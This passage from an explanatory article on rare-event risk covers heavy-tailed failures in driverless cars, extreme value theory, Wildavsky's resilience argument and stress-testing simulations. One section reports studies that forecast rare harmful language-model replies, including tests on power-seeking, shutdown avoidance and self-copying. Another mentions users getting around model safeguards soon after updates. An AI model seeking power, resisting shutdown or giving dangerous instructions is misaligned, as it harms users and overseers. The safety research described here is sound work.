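| Distance between surprises after the fixes | With luck, none are left | 1.01 million miles |

Each kind of rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that together they make up much of the risk. Engineers call this a heavy tail. With 100,000 kinds of rare event, a billion miles of testing improves the car by about 1%.

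Koopman chose these figures for illustration, and his slide on the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". A developer could tell which case applies from its own test records. Either car would meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would appear only once, but if there were 100,000, about 990 would. In the second case, Turing and Good's estimate gives a 99% chance that the next surprise would be of a new kind.

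The benefit of each fix also depends on how far it generalises. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a short post by Koopman, suggests using road data to think up whole classes of unusual situations. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into classes of 50, and a fix for one member works for the whole class. A billion miles of driving would then encounter about 39% of the classes, and the distance between surprises would rise to about 1.65 million miles. This is much better than the 1.01 million miles expected if each fix covered only one kind, but still a modest improvement for a billion miles of driving.

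Koopman has since become more doubtful that developers can generalise this way. In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he points out that a car can mishandle a situation that contains nothing unusual. A car stopped at a stop sign on a fixed post should drive on once a pedestrian leaning on the post has crossed, but it should stay put if a road worker is holding the sign. A pole, a person and a stop sign are all common in training data, but the correct action depends on how they are combined. He adds that retraining may not fix a known fault, and cites a *Wired* report on a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses. He thinks it will be "easily a decade" before companies catch enough of these cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if they ever do.

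Waymo's injury figures suggest that the surprises its cars have met so far did less harm than human error would have done over the same distance. The figures don't settle Koopman's argument, which is about how slowly further testing reduces the remaining risk and how much of that risk comes from events severe enough to matter but too rare to appear in the record.

### Extrapolating from the largest events

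Severity is the subject of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that uses the largest observations on record to estimate the chance of still larger ones. Engineers use it for grey swans such as storm waves. They choose a high threshold and look only at the waves that exceed it. For a wide class of distributions, as mathematicians proved in the 1970s, the excess over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follows the generalised Pareto formula:

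$$P(\text{excess} > y \mid \text{threshold exceeded}) = \left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape $\xi$ determines how fast the probability falls as $y$ grows. At $\xi = 0$ the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, so each further metre reduces the probability by the same factor. A positive shape gives a heavier tail, and a negative shape sets a limit that no wave can exceed.

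If the threshold is 10 metres and the scale is 1 metre, we can ask how likely a wave above 10 metres is to exceed 12 metres, a height engineers will often have seen, and how likely it is to exceed 20 metres, a height they may never have seen.

| Shape $\xi$ | Chance of exceeding the threshold by 2 m | Chance of exceeding it by 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.001 |
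| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

At 2 metres, where there are data, the four shapes give similar probabilities. At 10 metres, a shape of 0.3 gives a probability about 200 times that for a shape of 0. Engineers have to estimate the shape from the few waves above the threshold. With 100 such waves and a true shape of 0, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.1, so they could easily confuse a shape of 0 with one of 0.1. That mistake would change the estimated probability of a 20-metre wave by a factor of about 20.

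More data reduce this error, but they don't help if the extreme event has a different cause from the events on record. Suppose a harbour has recorded its highest wave each day for 10,000 days, about 27 years. Storms push the wave above the threshold on 1% of days, and the excesses fit a shape of 0. The formula then gives a 20-metre wave about once in 6,000 years. But the harbour lies below an unstable cliff, and a rockfall causes a wave of that size about once in 270 years, so the true risk is more than 20 times the forecast. There is a 90% chance that no such rockfall happened in the 27 years on record, in which case even a perfect fit to the data would describe only storm waves.

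Operators of driverless cars could make the same mistake with near misses. A record of hard braking behind careless drivers may help forecast rear-end collisions, but it contains no information about a faulty update that disables a whole fleet's brakes.

### Forecasting rare replies from language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem of scale. They test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, and the public then sends it billions. A model's replies to the same query also vary, so it may eventually answer a dangerous request that it has refused many times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability, $p$. Because $p$ is continuous, developers can measure how close a query comes to producing that behaviour even when every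 reply in the test was harmless.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, convert each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. They then assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share with a score above $\psi$ falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

This corresponds to a shape parameter of 0 in the generalised Pareto formula. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

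To illustrate the line with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-8}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves when the number of queries grows tenfold, and under the method it halves again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is therefore $10^{-2}$ for the riskiest query in 10,000 and $10^{-1}$ for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who saw no bad reply in 1,000 tests would still have reason to expect the riskiest of 100,000 queries to elicit one about one time in ten.

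In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used another model to write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples, mostly of 100 to 1,000 queries, and checked them against samples of at least 10,000. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model, which uses all the test scores rather than only the highest ten. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

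| Quantity forecast | Tail method | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method was clearly better, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal model. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

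Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or a keyword in it, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test on 10,000 queries sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The average error in the highest probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of the time the forecasts correctly predicted when it would exceed one half. The researchers also gave a model up to 100,000 different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in the highest probability of a bad answer was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers might not reflect its behaviour on open-ended prompts.

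In all these experiments, the test queries and the later queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when people start using a model differently or when attackers adapt to its defences. They also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones spans six.

Later work supports the general approach but does not close these gaps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used its own risk estimates for 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and found the forecast reliable. But this extrapolates by a factor of only about 2.3, and the 7,725 queries consisted of 309 queries in 25 paraphrases each.

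*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) examines the assumptions behind the straight line. The line must stay nearly straight up to the scale of deployment, but it doesn't for several common distributions, including the normal and the Pareto. The test must also include every kind of task that will matter later. If a kind of task is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the forecast "may badly under-predict", as in the rockfall problem. The paper's main experiments create this situation deliberately, so they can show the weakness but not how often it arises in ordinary use.

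When developers can specify which queries to expect, they can estimate a small probability directly instead of extrapolating. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, too small to measure by ordinary sampling. One technique breaks the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, give a probability of one in a billion.

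Developers can also replay past conversations to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) had a new model write the next reply in conversations with earlier models, then counted the bad replies. This method doesn't require developers to imagine each failure in advance, and they can check its forecasts after release. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation loses resolution when events are rare enough. By the rule of three, 100,000 replayed conversations without a bad reply are still compatible with 30,000 bad replies in a billion. Replay is hardest for models that use tools, because a faithful test may have to reconstruct the files, websites or other systems that the model could have changed.

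## The argument over foresight and resilience

Fitted tail distributions, replayed conversations and clean driving records all depend on past data that resemble the future event. Without such data, an operator with a limited budget can either guard against the specific dangers it can identify or build general resources for recovering from whatever happens. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that general resources are usually the better choice.

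### Wildavsky's premises

In *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of the book, Wildavsky defines anticipation as control by a central mind that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they appear, and to learn from them. For example, a government that bans a drug is practicing anticipation, while a drug industry that can develop medicines for new diseases provides resilience. A prepared fallback, such as a car's rule for unlit traffic lights, combines elements of both because it acts after the event but works only for an event that somebody foresaw. Spare staff and spare computing power are closer to Wildavsky's idea of resilience.

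The review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) sets out the premises of the argument. The "principle of uncertainty" is that nobody can be certain in advance what will prove dangerous. The "axiom of connectedness" is that the same acts and objects bring both safety and harm, so preventing a danger may also remove a protection. A ban on a drug, for example, spares some patients its side effects but leaves others untreated. The "rule of sacrifice" is that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts can take risks and sometimes fail, because otherwise it never learns to adapt. Wildavsky used this rule to argue against state rescues of large firms.

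He concluded that anticipation is the better strategy only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, which remedy works and how much of it to apply, and then act on that knowledge. If they can predict the danger or know the remedy, but not both, he still preferred to rely more on resilience, because a misjudged precaution can do harm and uses up resources.

A small model shows why both kinds of knowledge matter. Suppose that one of $n$ equally likely hazards will strike, and that an operator can afford safeguards against $k$ of them, each of which works with probability $q$. On average, the safeguards prevent a share $qk/n$ of the loss. If the same money would buy a general reserve that recovers a share $r$ of the loss from any hazard, the reserve is better when

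$$r > \frac{qk}{n}.$$

Suppose an operator can buy either ten safeguards, each of which stops a different hazard 90% of the time, or a reserve that recovers 30% of any loss. If there are 20 equally likely hazards, the safeguards prevent 45% of the expected loss and are the better choice. With 100 hazards they prevent only 9%, so the reserve is better. The reserve is also better with 20 hazards if the engineers are unsure of the remedies and each safeguard works only 20% of the time. Real hazards are not equally likely, and an operator who guards against the most likely ones will prevent more of the loss than these calculations suggest.

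Wildavsky made an earlier version of the argument in *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated 1 April 1979, days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He wrote that possible evils are endless compared with those that have occurred, and that proving a new technology harmless means ruling out one hypothetical after another. He argued that the cost of doing so drives out small organisations. The large ones that remain all protect themselves in the same way, so an unexpected event is more likely to be catastrophic, and the resources for dealing with it have already gone into prevention. He recommended a variety of energy sources, since solar power might be vulnerable to a change in climate that nuclear power could withstand. He would also have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had come to dominate the industry.

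*A Black Swan Hypothesis* raises a similar problem for worst-case controllers. If designers add every rare disaster to the disturbance set, the controller avoids useful actions, like a person who won't deposit a cheque because the bank might fail.

In his letter, Wildavsky accepted that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond, and proposed using foresight to guard against the most likely or most dangerous threats. His historical evidence for going no further is weak, because the trend he cites is compatible with either strategy. He observed that society has become safer despite a steady supply of new hazards, and inferred that the benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Short replies that many of these hazards were newly discovered rather than new, and that some of the improvement came from public health monitoring, in which governments played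 an anticipatory role.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

If nobody can survive or reverse a harm, the reserve recovers nothing and $r$ is zero. Any safeguard that might work is then better than the reserve, however many hazards there are, although with 100 hazards the ten safeguards prevent only 9% of the expected loss. Wildavsky's preference for resilience fails in this case, as he partly conceded when he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

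The concession covers only dangers that somebody has named. No specific safeguard exists against an irreversible black swan, and recovery is impossible, so the remaining option is to limit how much any single event can destroy. The rule of sacrifice offers a way to do this, because a whole can survive the loss of a part. But as Short points out, backups divide a risk only if they fail independently, and the parts of large, tightly coupled systems often don't. Cars that share software can suffer a common-cause failure, so they count as a single part. An operator can follow Wildavsky's rule by installing an update in ten cars and waiting before installing it in the rest, instead of updating the whole fleet overnight.

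Short also mentions possible environmental tipping points, beyond which recovery may be impossible. Trial and error can find such a point only by crossing it.

Even when a company survives a fatal crash and learns from it, the rule does little for the passenger who died. Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and gives little attention to who bears them. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that technologies that concentrate harm on a few victims are the least acceptable, and recommends spreading the financial loss. Compensation can spread that loss, but it can't make up for a death.

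### Watching the reserve

An operator who accepts Wildavsky's argument still has to decide how large a reserve to keep. Longstaff (2018), in *Implementation and Measurement of Strategies for the Unpredictable*, considers resilience most useful against risks that people can neither prevent nor predict, and has always resisted the idea of measuring it for that reason. Zhu proposes measuring it as the total performance lost after an event, but this loss can be calculated only once the event has happened or been simulated.

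David Woods, a researcher in resilience engineering, focuses on how much capacity to adapt a system has left. He uses the term "graceful extensibility" for a system's ability to stretch when events push it to the limits of its design, where a brittle system would collapse. In *Resilience and the Ability to Anticipate*, Woods advises continually checking whether the present capacity to adapt will meet future demands, because people who miss signs of its decline risk a sudden failure. This is a form of foresight about the system's remaining capacity, and it doesn't require anyone to identify the hazard in advance.

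For example, suppose a robotaxi company has 30 remote-assistance staff who answer questions from its cars, and each can handle 20 questions an hour, for a total of 600. At 700 questions an hour, the backlog would grow by 100 every hour. If questions climb from the usual 300 an hour to 540, a manager can call in more staff or take cars off the road without knowing whether the cause is a flood or a street festival. This approach depends on demand rising gradually. If demand jumps from 300 to 3,000 at once, the time to react may run out before anyone can add capacity.

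### Gaining from shocks

Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that benefit from shocks. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025), which urges AI researchers to adopt the idea, quotes him as saying that the resilient "resists shocks and stays the same", while the antifragile "gets better". Wildavsky's concept of resilience already included some of this improvement, since he expected people to learn from errors and recover in better shape.

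Jin and Lee's examples work in two ways. Some financial contracts gain from volatility without learning. The right to buy a share for 100 pays nothing if the price stays at 100, but it pays 5 on average if the price is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, because the holder can decline to buy at a loss. Vaccination and exercise help because the body changes in response to moderate stress. Safety engineers mostly hope for this second kind of gain, which depends on the dose of stress.

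### A true process and a perceived one

Jin and Lee's argument builds on *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, which they both co-wrote. That paper proposes that black swans can arise in an unchanging world because people misjudge how likely and how severe events are. One example is Victor Prather, who ascended to 113,720 feet in a balloon in May 1961 to test a space suit. The test succeeded. After landing in the sea, Prather opened his faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when his suit filled with water. The sea and the suit had not changed, but the planners had underestimated the risk of an open faceplate.

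The formal account uses a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each action in each state. A policy specifies an action for every state, and its value is the expected total reward. The paper compares the true process $M$ with a perceived process $M^\dagger$, in which one function distorts the rewards and another distorts the probabilities. A rare combination of state and action counts as a black swan only if it seems impossible to the agent and the agent underestimates the resulting loss by more than a set amount.

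Misperception doesn't always lead to a bad decision. In a one-step problem, the agent takes the action with the highest reward, and its choice stays the same because the distortion doesn't change the ranking of rewards. With two states, the agent picks the action most likely to lead to the better state, and the distortion doesn't change the ranking of probabilities either.

With three states and two steps, the order is no longer enough, because the agent may have to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a small but certain one. Suppose the three states are insured, unharmed and ruined, insurance costs 15, and an uninsured person has a 1% chance of losing 2,000. Insurance is the better choice because the average loss without it is 20. Someone who perceives the 1% as zero will decline it, even if they judge the size of the loss correctly.

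The two-state result relies on an assumption, stated only in the proof, that no rewards or costs arise before the last step. Precautions usually have an immediate cost. If the agent incurs the cost of 15 at the start, misperception can change the best policy even with only two states, harmed and unharmed.

The paper's insurance example also fits its theory poorly. The possible loss is 1,000 and the average loss is only 10, yet most people would pay a premium of 15. They overweight the rare loss, whereas the paper's definition of a black swan requires them to ignore it. The theorems describe what happens when people ignore rare losses, but do not show how common this is.

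More experience doesn't correct the error if the agent sees that experience through the same distortion. Its estimate of a policy's value converges on the perceived value instead of the true one. Under certain conditions, the difference between these two values is at least proportional to

$$\frac{\big[(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,\epsilon_{\min}-R_{bs}\,\epsilon_{bs}\big]\,(R_{\max}-R_{bs})\,C_{bs}}{R_{\max}^2}.$$

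Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible loss, and $R_{bs}$ is the loss above which the agent's underestimate exceeds $C_{bs}$. The black swans' probabilities lie between $\epsilon_{\min}$ and $\epsilon_{bs}$. The bound rises when the agent underestimates losses more severely or when the least likely black swan becomes more likely.

The bound is informative only if the term in square brackets is positive. Because $\epsilon_{\min}$ can't exceed $\epsilon_{bs}$, this requires $R_{bs}$ to be less than half of $R_{\max}$, so the agent must seriously underestimate more than half the range of possible losses. With a largest loss of 1,000 and probabilities between 0.001 and 0.002, the term is 0.4 if the misjudgement begins at losses of 200, but −0.2 if it begins at 400. The theorem therefore gives no useful bound for an operator who misjudges only the worst disasters. The theorem also compares two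 valuations of the same policy, and a wrong valuation does no harm if no better policy exists.

### An event that nobody imagined

The formal account assumes that the true and perceived processes contain the same states, which seems to exclude events that nobody imagined. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* handles such events by adding the missing state to the perceived process with zero probability of being reached, so the state doesn't influence any decision.

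This describes behaviour before the event well enough, since a system is equally unprotected whether its designers dismissed the event or never imagined it. But the remedies differ. Designers who dismissed the event can raise their estimate of its probability after seeing better evidence, which is the kind of correction the paper recommends. If they never imagined it, they have no estimate to raise, so someone must first add it to the list of possible events, perhaps along with an action that nobody had considered either.

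The perceived process also misrepresents people who know that their list of possible states is incomplete. It gives every unimagined state a probability of zero, so a general reserve against such states has no value. Yet an operator whose log contains many one-off events can use Turing and Good's estimate to put a positive probability on meeting something new, and can pay for spare capacity on that basis. A modeller could add a state called "something else" with a positive probability, but would still have to guess how bad it is and how much the reserve would help. The formal account therefore fits Aven's third category, events judged negligible, better than it fits events unknown to everyone.

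### Whether black swans are inevitable

Jin and Lee turn this account into a measure they call the robustness gap:

$$\Delta(t) = V_M(\pi^*) - V_M(\pi_t^\dagger).$$

The policy $\pi^*$ is the best in the true process, while $\pi_t^\dagger$ is the best in the agent's model at time $t$. A large gap between their values in the true process counts as a black swan event.

They prove a lower bound on the gap under three conditions. The agent's model values the truly best policy correctly to within $\epsilon$, misjudges the chosen policy by at least $c$, and rates the chosen policy above the best one by at most $\delta$. Then

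$$\Delta(t) \ge c - \delta - \epsilon.$$

For example, suppose the best policy is worth 90 in reality and 88 in the model. The agent prefers a policy worth 93 in the model but 53 in reality, an overestimate of 40. The gap in real value is 37, and the bound guarantees at least $40-5-2=33$.

The calculation is sound, but it assumes a severe misjudgement. To justify this assumption, Jin and Lee cite a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, "one can construct" a misperception that makes a disastrous policy look best. The theorem doesn't support their conclusion that black swans are inevitable in sufficiently rich environments, because the possibility of constructing a misperception doesn't show that any given agent has it. It is also stronger than the theorem they adapt, which establishes only that some process with three states and two steps has a different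 best policy under misperception. Their version fails in an environment where every action brings the same reward, because no misperception can do any harm there.

Their case for inevitability therefore depends on observation. They point out that researchers considered several kinds of attack on machine-learning systems unlikely or impractical until someone demonstrated them, and that users often find ways around a language model's safeguards within days of an update. This is good evidence that serious gaps are common in systems under attack. They also argue that, because AI researchers disagree about extreme risks, at least one camp must be misjudging them. That is true, but it doesn't follow that the mistaken camp runs any particular system, or that its mistake is too little caution rather than too much.

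### Surviving the lesson

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its average robustness gap since the start falls over time as people revise their model, and fragile if that average rises. For example, successive gaps of 40, 30 and 20 have running averages of 40, 35 and 30, so the system is antifragile.

Gaps of 100, 10 and 10 also meet the definition, because their running average falls from 100 to 55 to 40, even if the first gap destroyed the system or killed its users. Learning from a shock requires someone to survive it, but the average doesn't account for irreversible harm. The definition doesn't require a shock either, since research without one could reduce the gap just as well. Calculating the gap exactly requires knowing the true process. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model that people can build, but the measure then omits any event missing from that model.

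One proposal for addressing worries about safety is to use shocks that people can recover from. Engineers would test systems in simulators, isolated networks or small trials, and release updates in phases, while keeping conventional safeguards in place. Wildavsky likewise wanted people to sample the unknown in small doses. Jin and Lee acknowledge that avoiding black swans perfectly is unrealistic, and that designing methods that steadily shrink the gap remains an open problem.

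Small trials work for dangers that appear on a small scale. An unexpected event that a fleet of 1,000 cars would encounter about once a month has only about a 1% chance of occurring in a month-long trial with ten cars, and a trial that small can't reveal a failure that requires hundreds of cars in one place. Simulators can run far more miles and crash as many cars as engineers like, but they contain only the kinds of objects and faults their builders included. These can still combine in ways the builders didn't expect.

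## Simulation studies that search for failures before deployment

If events in a simulator happen as often as they do in real traffic, unexpected combinations of them are as rare in simulation as on the road. Engineers can make dangerous events more common and correct for the change afterwards, or train a program to steer the simulation towards a failure.

### Drawing dangerous cases more often

Plain random simulation, which engineers call Monte Carlo simulation, runs $n$ trips and divides the number of crashes by $n$. If each trip has a small probability $p$ of a crash, the expected number of crashes is $np$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{np}$. Knowing the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence, requires

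$$1.645\sqrt{np}\le 0.3\,np, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{30}{p}.$$

For a crash rate of one in a million, this means 30 million trips, of which only about 30 end in a crash.

Importance sampling needs far fewer. Engineers draw dangerous trips more often than they occur in reality, then give each crash a weight that cancels the exaggeration. If a trip $x$ has probability $P(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the altered simulator, the estimated crash rate is

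$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{crashes}}\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Suppose a car crashes only when another driver cuts in sharply. Such cut-ins happen on 1 trip in 100,000, and a tenth of them end in a crash, so the car's crash rate is one in a million. The engineers change the simulator so that someone cuts in on half of all trips. Cut-ins are now 50,000 times as common as on the road, so each crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 1,000 trips, the engineers would expect about 500 cut-ins and 50 crashes, for an estimated crash rate of $50/50{,}000/1{,}000$, or one in a million. About 570 trips would give the precision that previously took 30 million.

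The correction works only for crashes that the altered simulator can still produce. Suppose the same car also hits every overturned lorry it meets, which happens on one trip in a million, so that its true crash rate is two in a million. If the simulator contains no lorries, the estimate stays at one in a million, and running more trips only makes the engineers more confident in it. If lorries appear at their natural rate, 1,000 trips will almost certainly include none. If one did appear, the crash would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate to about 1 in 500.

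Calculating the weights also requires knowing how common the dangerous event is. If drivers cut in ten times as often as they do in the traffic data, the true crash rate from cut-ins is ten times the estimate.

### The curse of rarity

A real trip involves many drivers making decisions every moment, so engineers can't choose by hand which decisions to alter. They can train a neural network to choose, but the rarity of dangerous events also makes the training difficult. Liu and Feng (2022) explain why in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by averaging many small corrections, one from each piece of data. Most driving data contain no danger, so their safety-related corrections average out to zero, but the random variation in them obscures the few corrections that matter.

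They prove that leaving out the harmless data doesn't change the average correction. If a share $\rho$ of the data is critical, and corrections are equally large in harmless and critical moments, leaving out the harmless data also reduces the variance by a factor of at least $1/\rho$. With one critical moment in a million, the variance falls by a factor of a million or more. Corrections are most plausibly equal in size at the start of training, when the network's settings are still random.

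Liu and Feng call this rarity, together with the complexity of traffic, the root cause of the safety problem in driverless cars. Their theorem explains why learning from ordinary driving is slow, but not how much of the cars' remaining risk is due to slow learning. It also requires someone to recognise the critical moments beforehand. Liu and Feng say that training on crashes alone isn't enough, because a network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

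Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, turned this idea into a test method. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error with a reward for success. In a first experiment, the network controlled the eight cars nearest to the car under test and received a reward of 20 whenever that car crashed. Every tenth of a second, each of the eight could change lanes or pick one of 31 accelerations. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The dense version learned to cause crashes by ignoring every moment at which a crash within about a second was impossible, which removed 99.3% of the time steps. In one crash, three cars boxed in the car under test. In another, a car cut in and forced it to brake, and 2.8 seconds later a second car moved into its path.

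Training the network to measure a crash rate is harder, because the weight of a trip is a product with one factor for each altered decision. Suppose each factor is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. The average product is always 1, but the average of its square is about 3 after five decisions and about 5 billion after a hundred, so a handful of trips would dominate the estimate. Feng and colleagues therefore altered the driving of only a few cars at selected moments, and rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the estimate.

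They then tested a Lincoln MKZ hybrid, running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway track and an urban track in Michigan. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so nobody was hurt in a crash. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
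| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The simulated results are better supported. On the two-lane highway, the researchers also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic, where the car crashed about once in 6.3 million tests. In the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 310 tests. After weighting, the two sets of tests gave the same rates of different crash types and the same impact speeds, within the precision of the experiment. The same traffic also made testing a second driving program about 1,000 times faster without retraining, which is useful to companies that update their software often.

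The larger speed-ups on the tracks have no such check, because nobody can drive 25 million tests on a track. That figure must have been calculated, and the estimate from 156 tests is only as accurate as the model of natural driving used to compute the weights.

Feng and colleagues mention a scheme that sorts the features of a driving scene into six layers, and say they mainly varied two, road geometry and moving objects. They left weather, road furniture and temporary changes to the road for later work, so their traffic could surround a car in unscripted ways, but the tests could not include a broken traffic light.

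### The likeliest path to a collision

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure, instead of estimating how often failures occur. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace an older system, TCAS.

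A learning agent takes the part of the environment. At each step it chooses a disturbance $x$, in this case how the pilots fly when they are not following an instruction, and receives the reward

$$R=\begin{cases}\ln P(x) & \text{at each step before the end,}\\ R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure,}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft, which gives the agent feedback on how near it is to a collision. The logarithm favors probable disturbances. Three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each add $3\ln 0.1$, or about −6.9, to the total reward, while a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 100,000 adds about −11.5. The reward therefore favors the path with three disturbances, which is 100 times as likely.

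The agent controls only the numbers that seed the simulator's random events, and it can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same numbers. The researchers could therefore test ACAS X as the agency supplied it, without access to the software's internal state.

In this study, a near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The agent found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters, with the same computing time, found none. The encounters began from positions likely to lead to a near collision, and the agent then made them worse, so the 18% is not an estimate of the risk in flight.

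Few of the near collisions had a single cause. In one, two aircraft turned towards each other and crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the upper one. In some of the three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages between the aircraft led ACAS X to give all of them the same climb rate, so they closed in without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X team already knew of this fault, but the search found it without a hint, which confirmed that the method can find a real weakness.

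Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters that one system handles and the other doesn't. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS succeeded, and 39 on which the reverse happened. This fits the results of large random simulations, in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near collisions than TCAS. The 28 paths show a tradeoff in ACAS X. It warns later than TCAS to spare pilots needless alerts, but a late warning sometimes leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

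A collision may still be possible even if the agent doesn't find one. Finding the most likely path to a collision also doesn't measure the total risk, which could come mostly from thousands of less likely paths, as in Koopman's case with 100,000 kinds of surprise. The simulator had noise-free sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so no search, however long, could find a collision caused by a faulty altitude reading or by a pilot who ignored the instruction throughout.

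### Generated scenes

Developers can also train a car on simulated near misses. University of Michigan (2026) reports on a *Nature Communications* study in which researchers combined simulated and real near misses with crash data and improved safety by "up to 90%". This directly supports Liu and Feng's advice to learn from near misses. However, an "up to" figure gives only the best result, and a reduction in simulated crashes would be weaker evidence of safety on real roads than a reduction in real crashes.

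Other developers generate the whole scene, including what the sensors would record. Waymo (2026) introduced such a system, the Waymo World Model, in February. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that was trained on a very large number of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Waymo trained it further to produce matching data for cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Engineers can describe a scene in words, rearrange the road and its users, or replay a recorded drive with the car acting differently. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into the data that a Waymo car would have recorded.

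Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. Waymo says the model can simulate situations its fleet has never observed and will prepare its cars for them. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) also describes the generated worlds as a way to train the driving system on unusual cases.

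Waymo's announcement supports these claims with sample scenes and gives no measured effect on driving. The scenes look realistic to a person, but a car trained on them may learn to respond wrongly if real floodwater reflects laser light differently from the generated kind. The company can't check this against its own recordings if its fleet has never driven into such a flood. Generated scenes also have no natural probability $P(x)$, so engineers can count how many of them a car handles but can't weight the failures to estimate a crash rate.

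A convincing test would keep some real rare events out of training, train one version of the software with generated scenes and one without, and compare the two on those events. But developers have few such events. Suppose there are 20, the version trained without generated scenes fails on ten, and the other version fixes five of these failures without adding new ones. If the generated scenes made no difference and each change were equally likely to be a fix or a new failure, all five changes would still go the same way one time in 16. A developer who generates millions of rare cases may therefore still have too few real ones to show that training on generated scenes helps.

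### Changing the point of view

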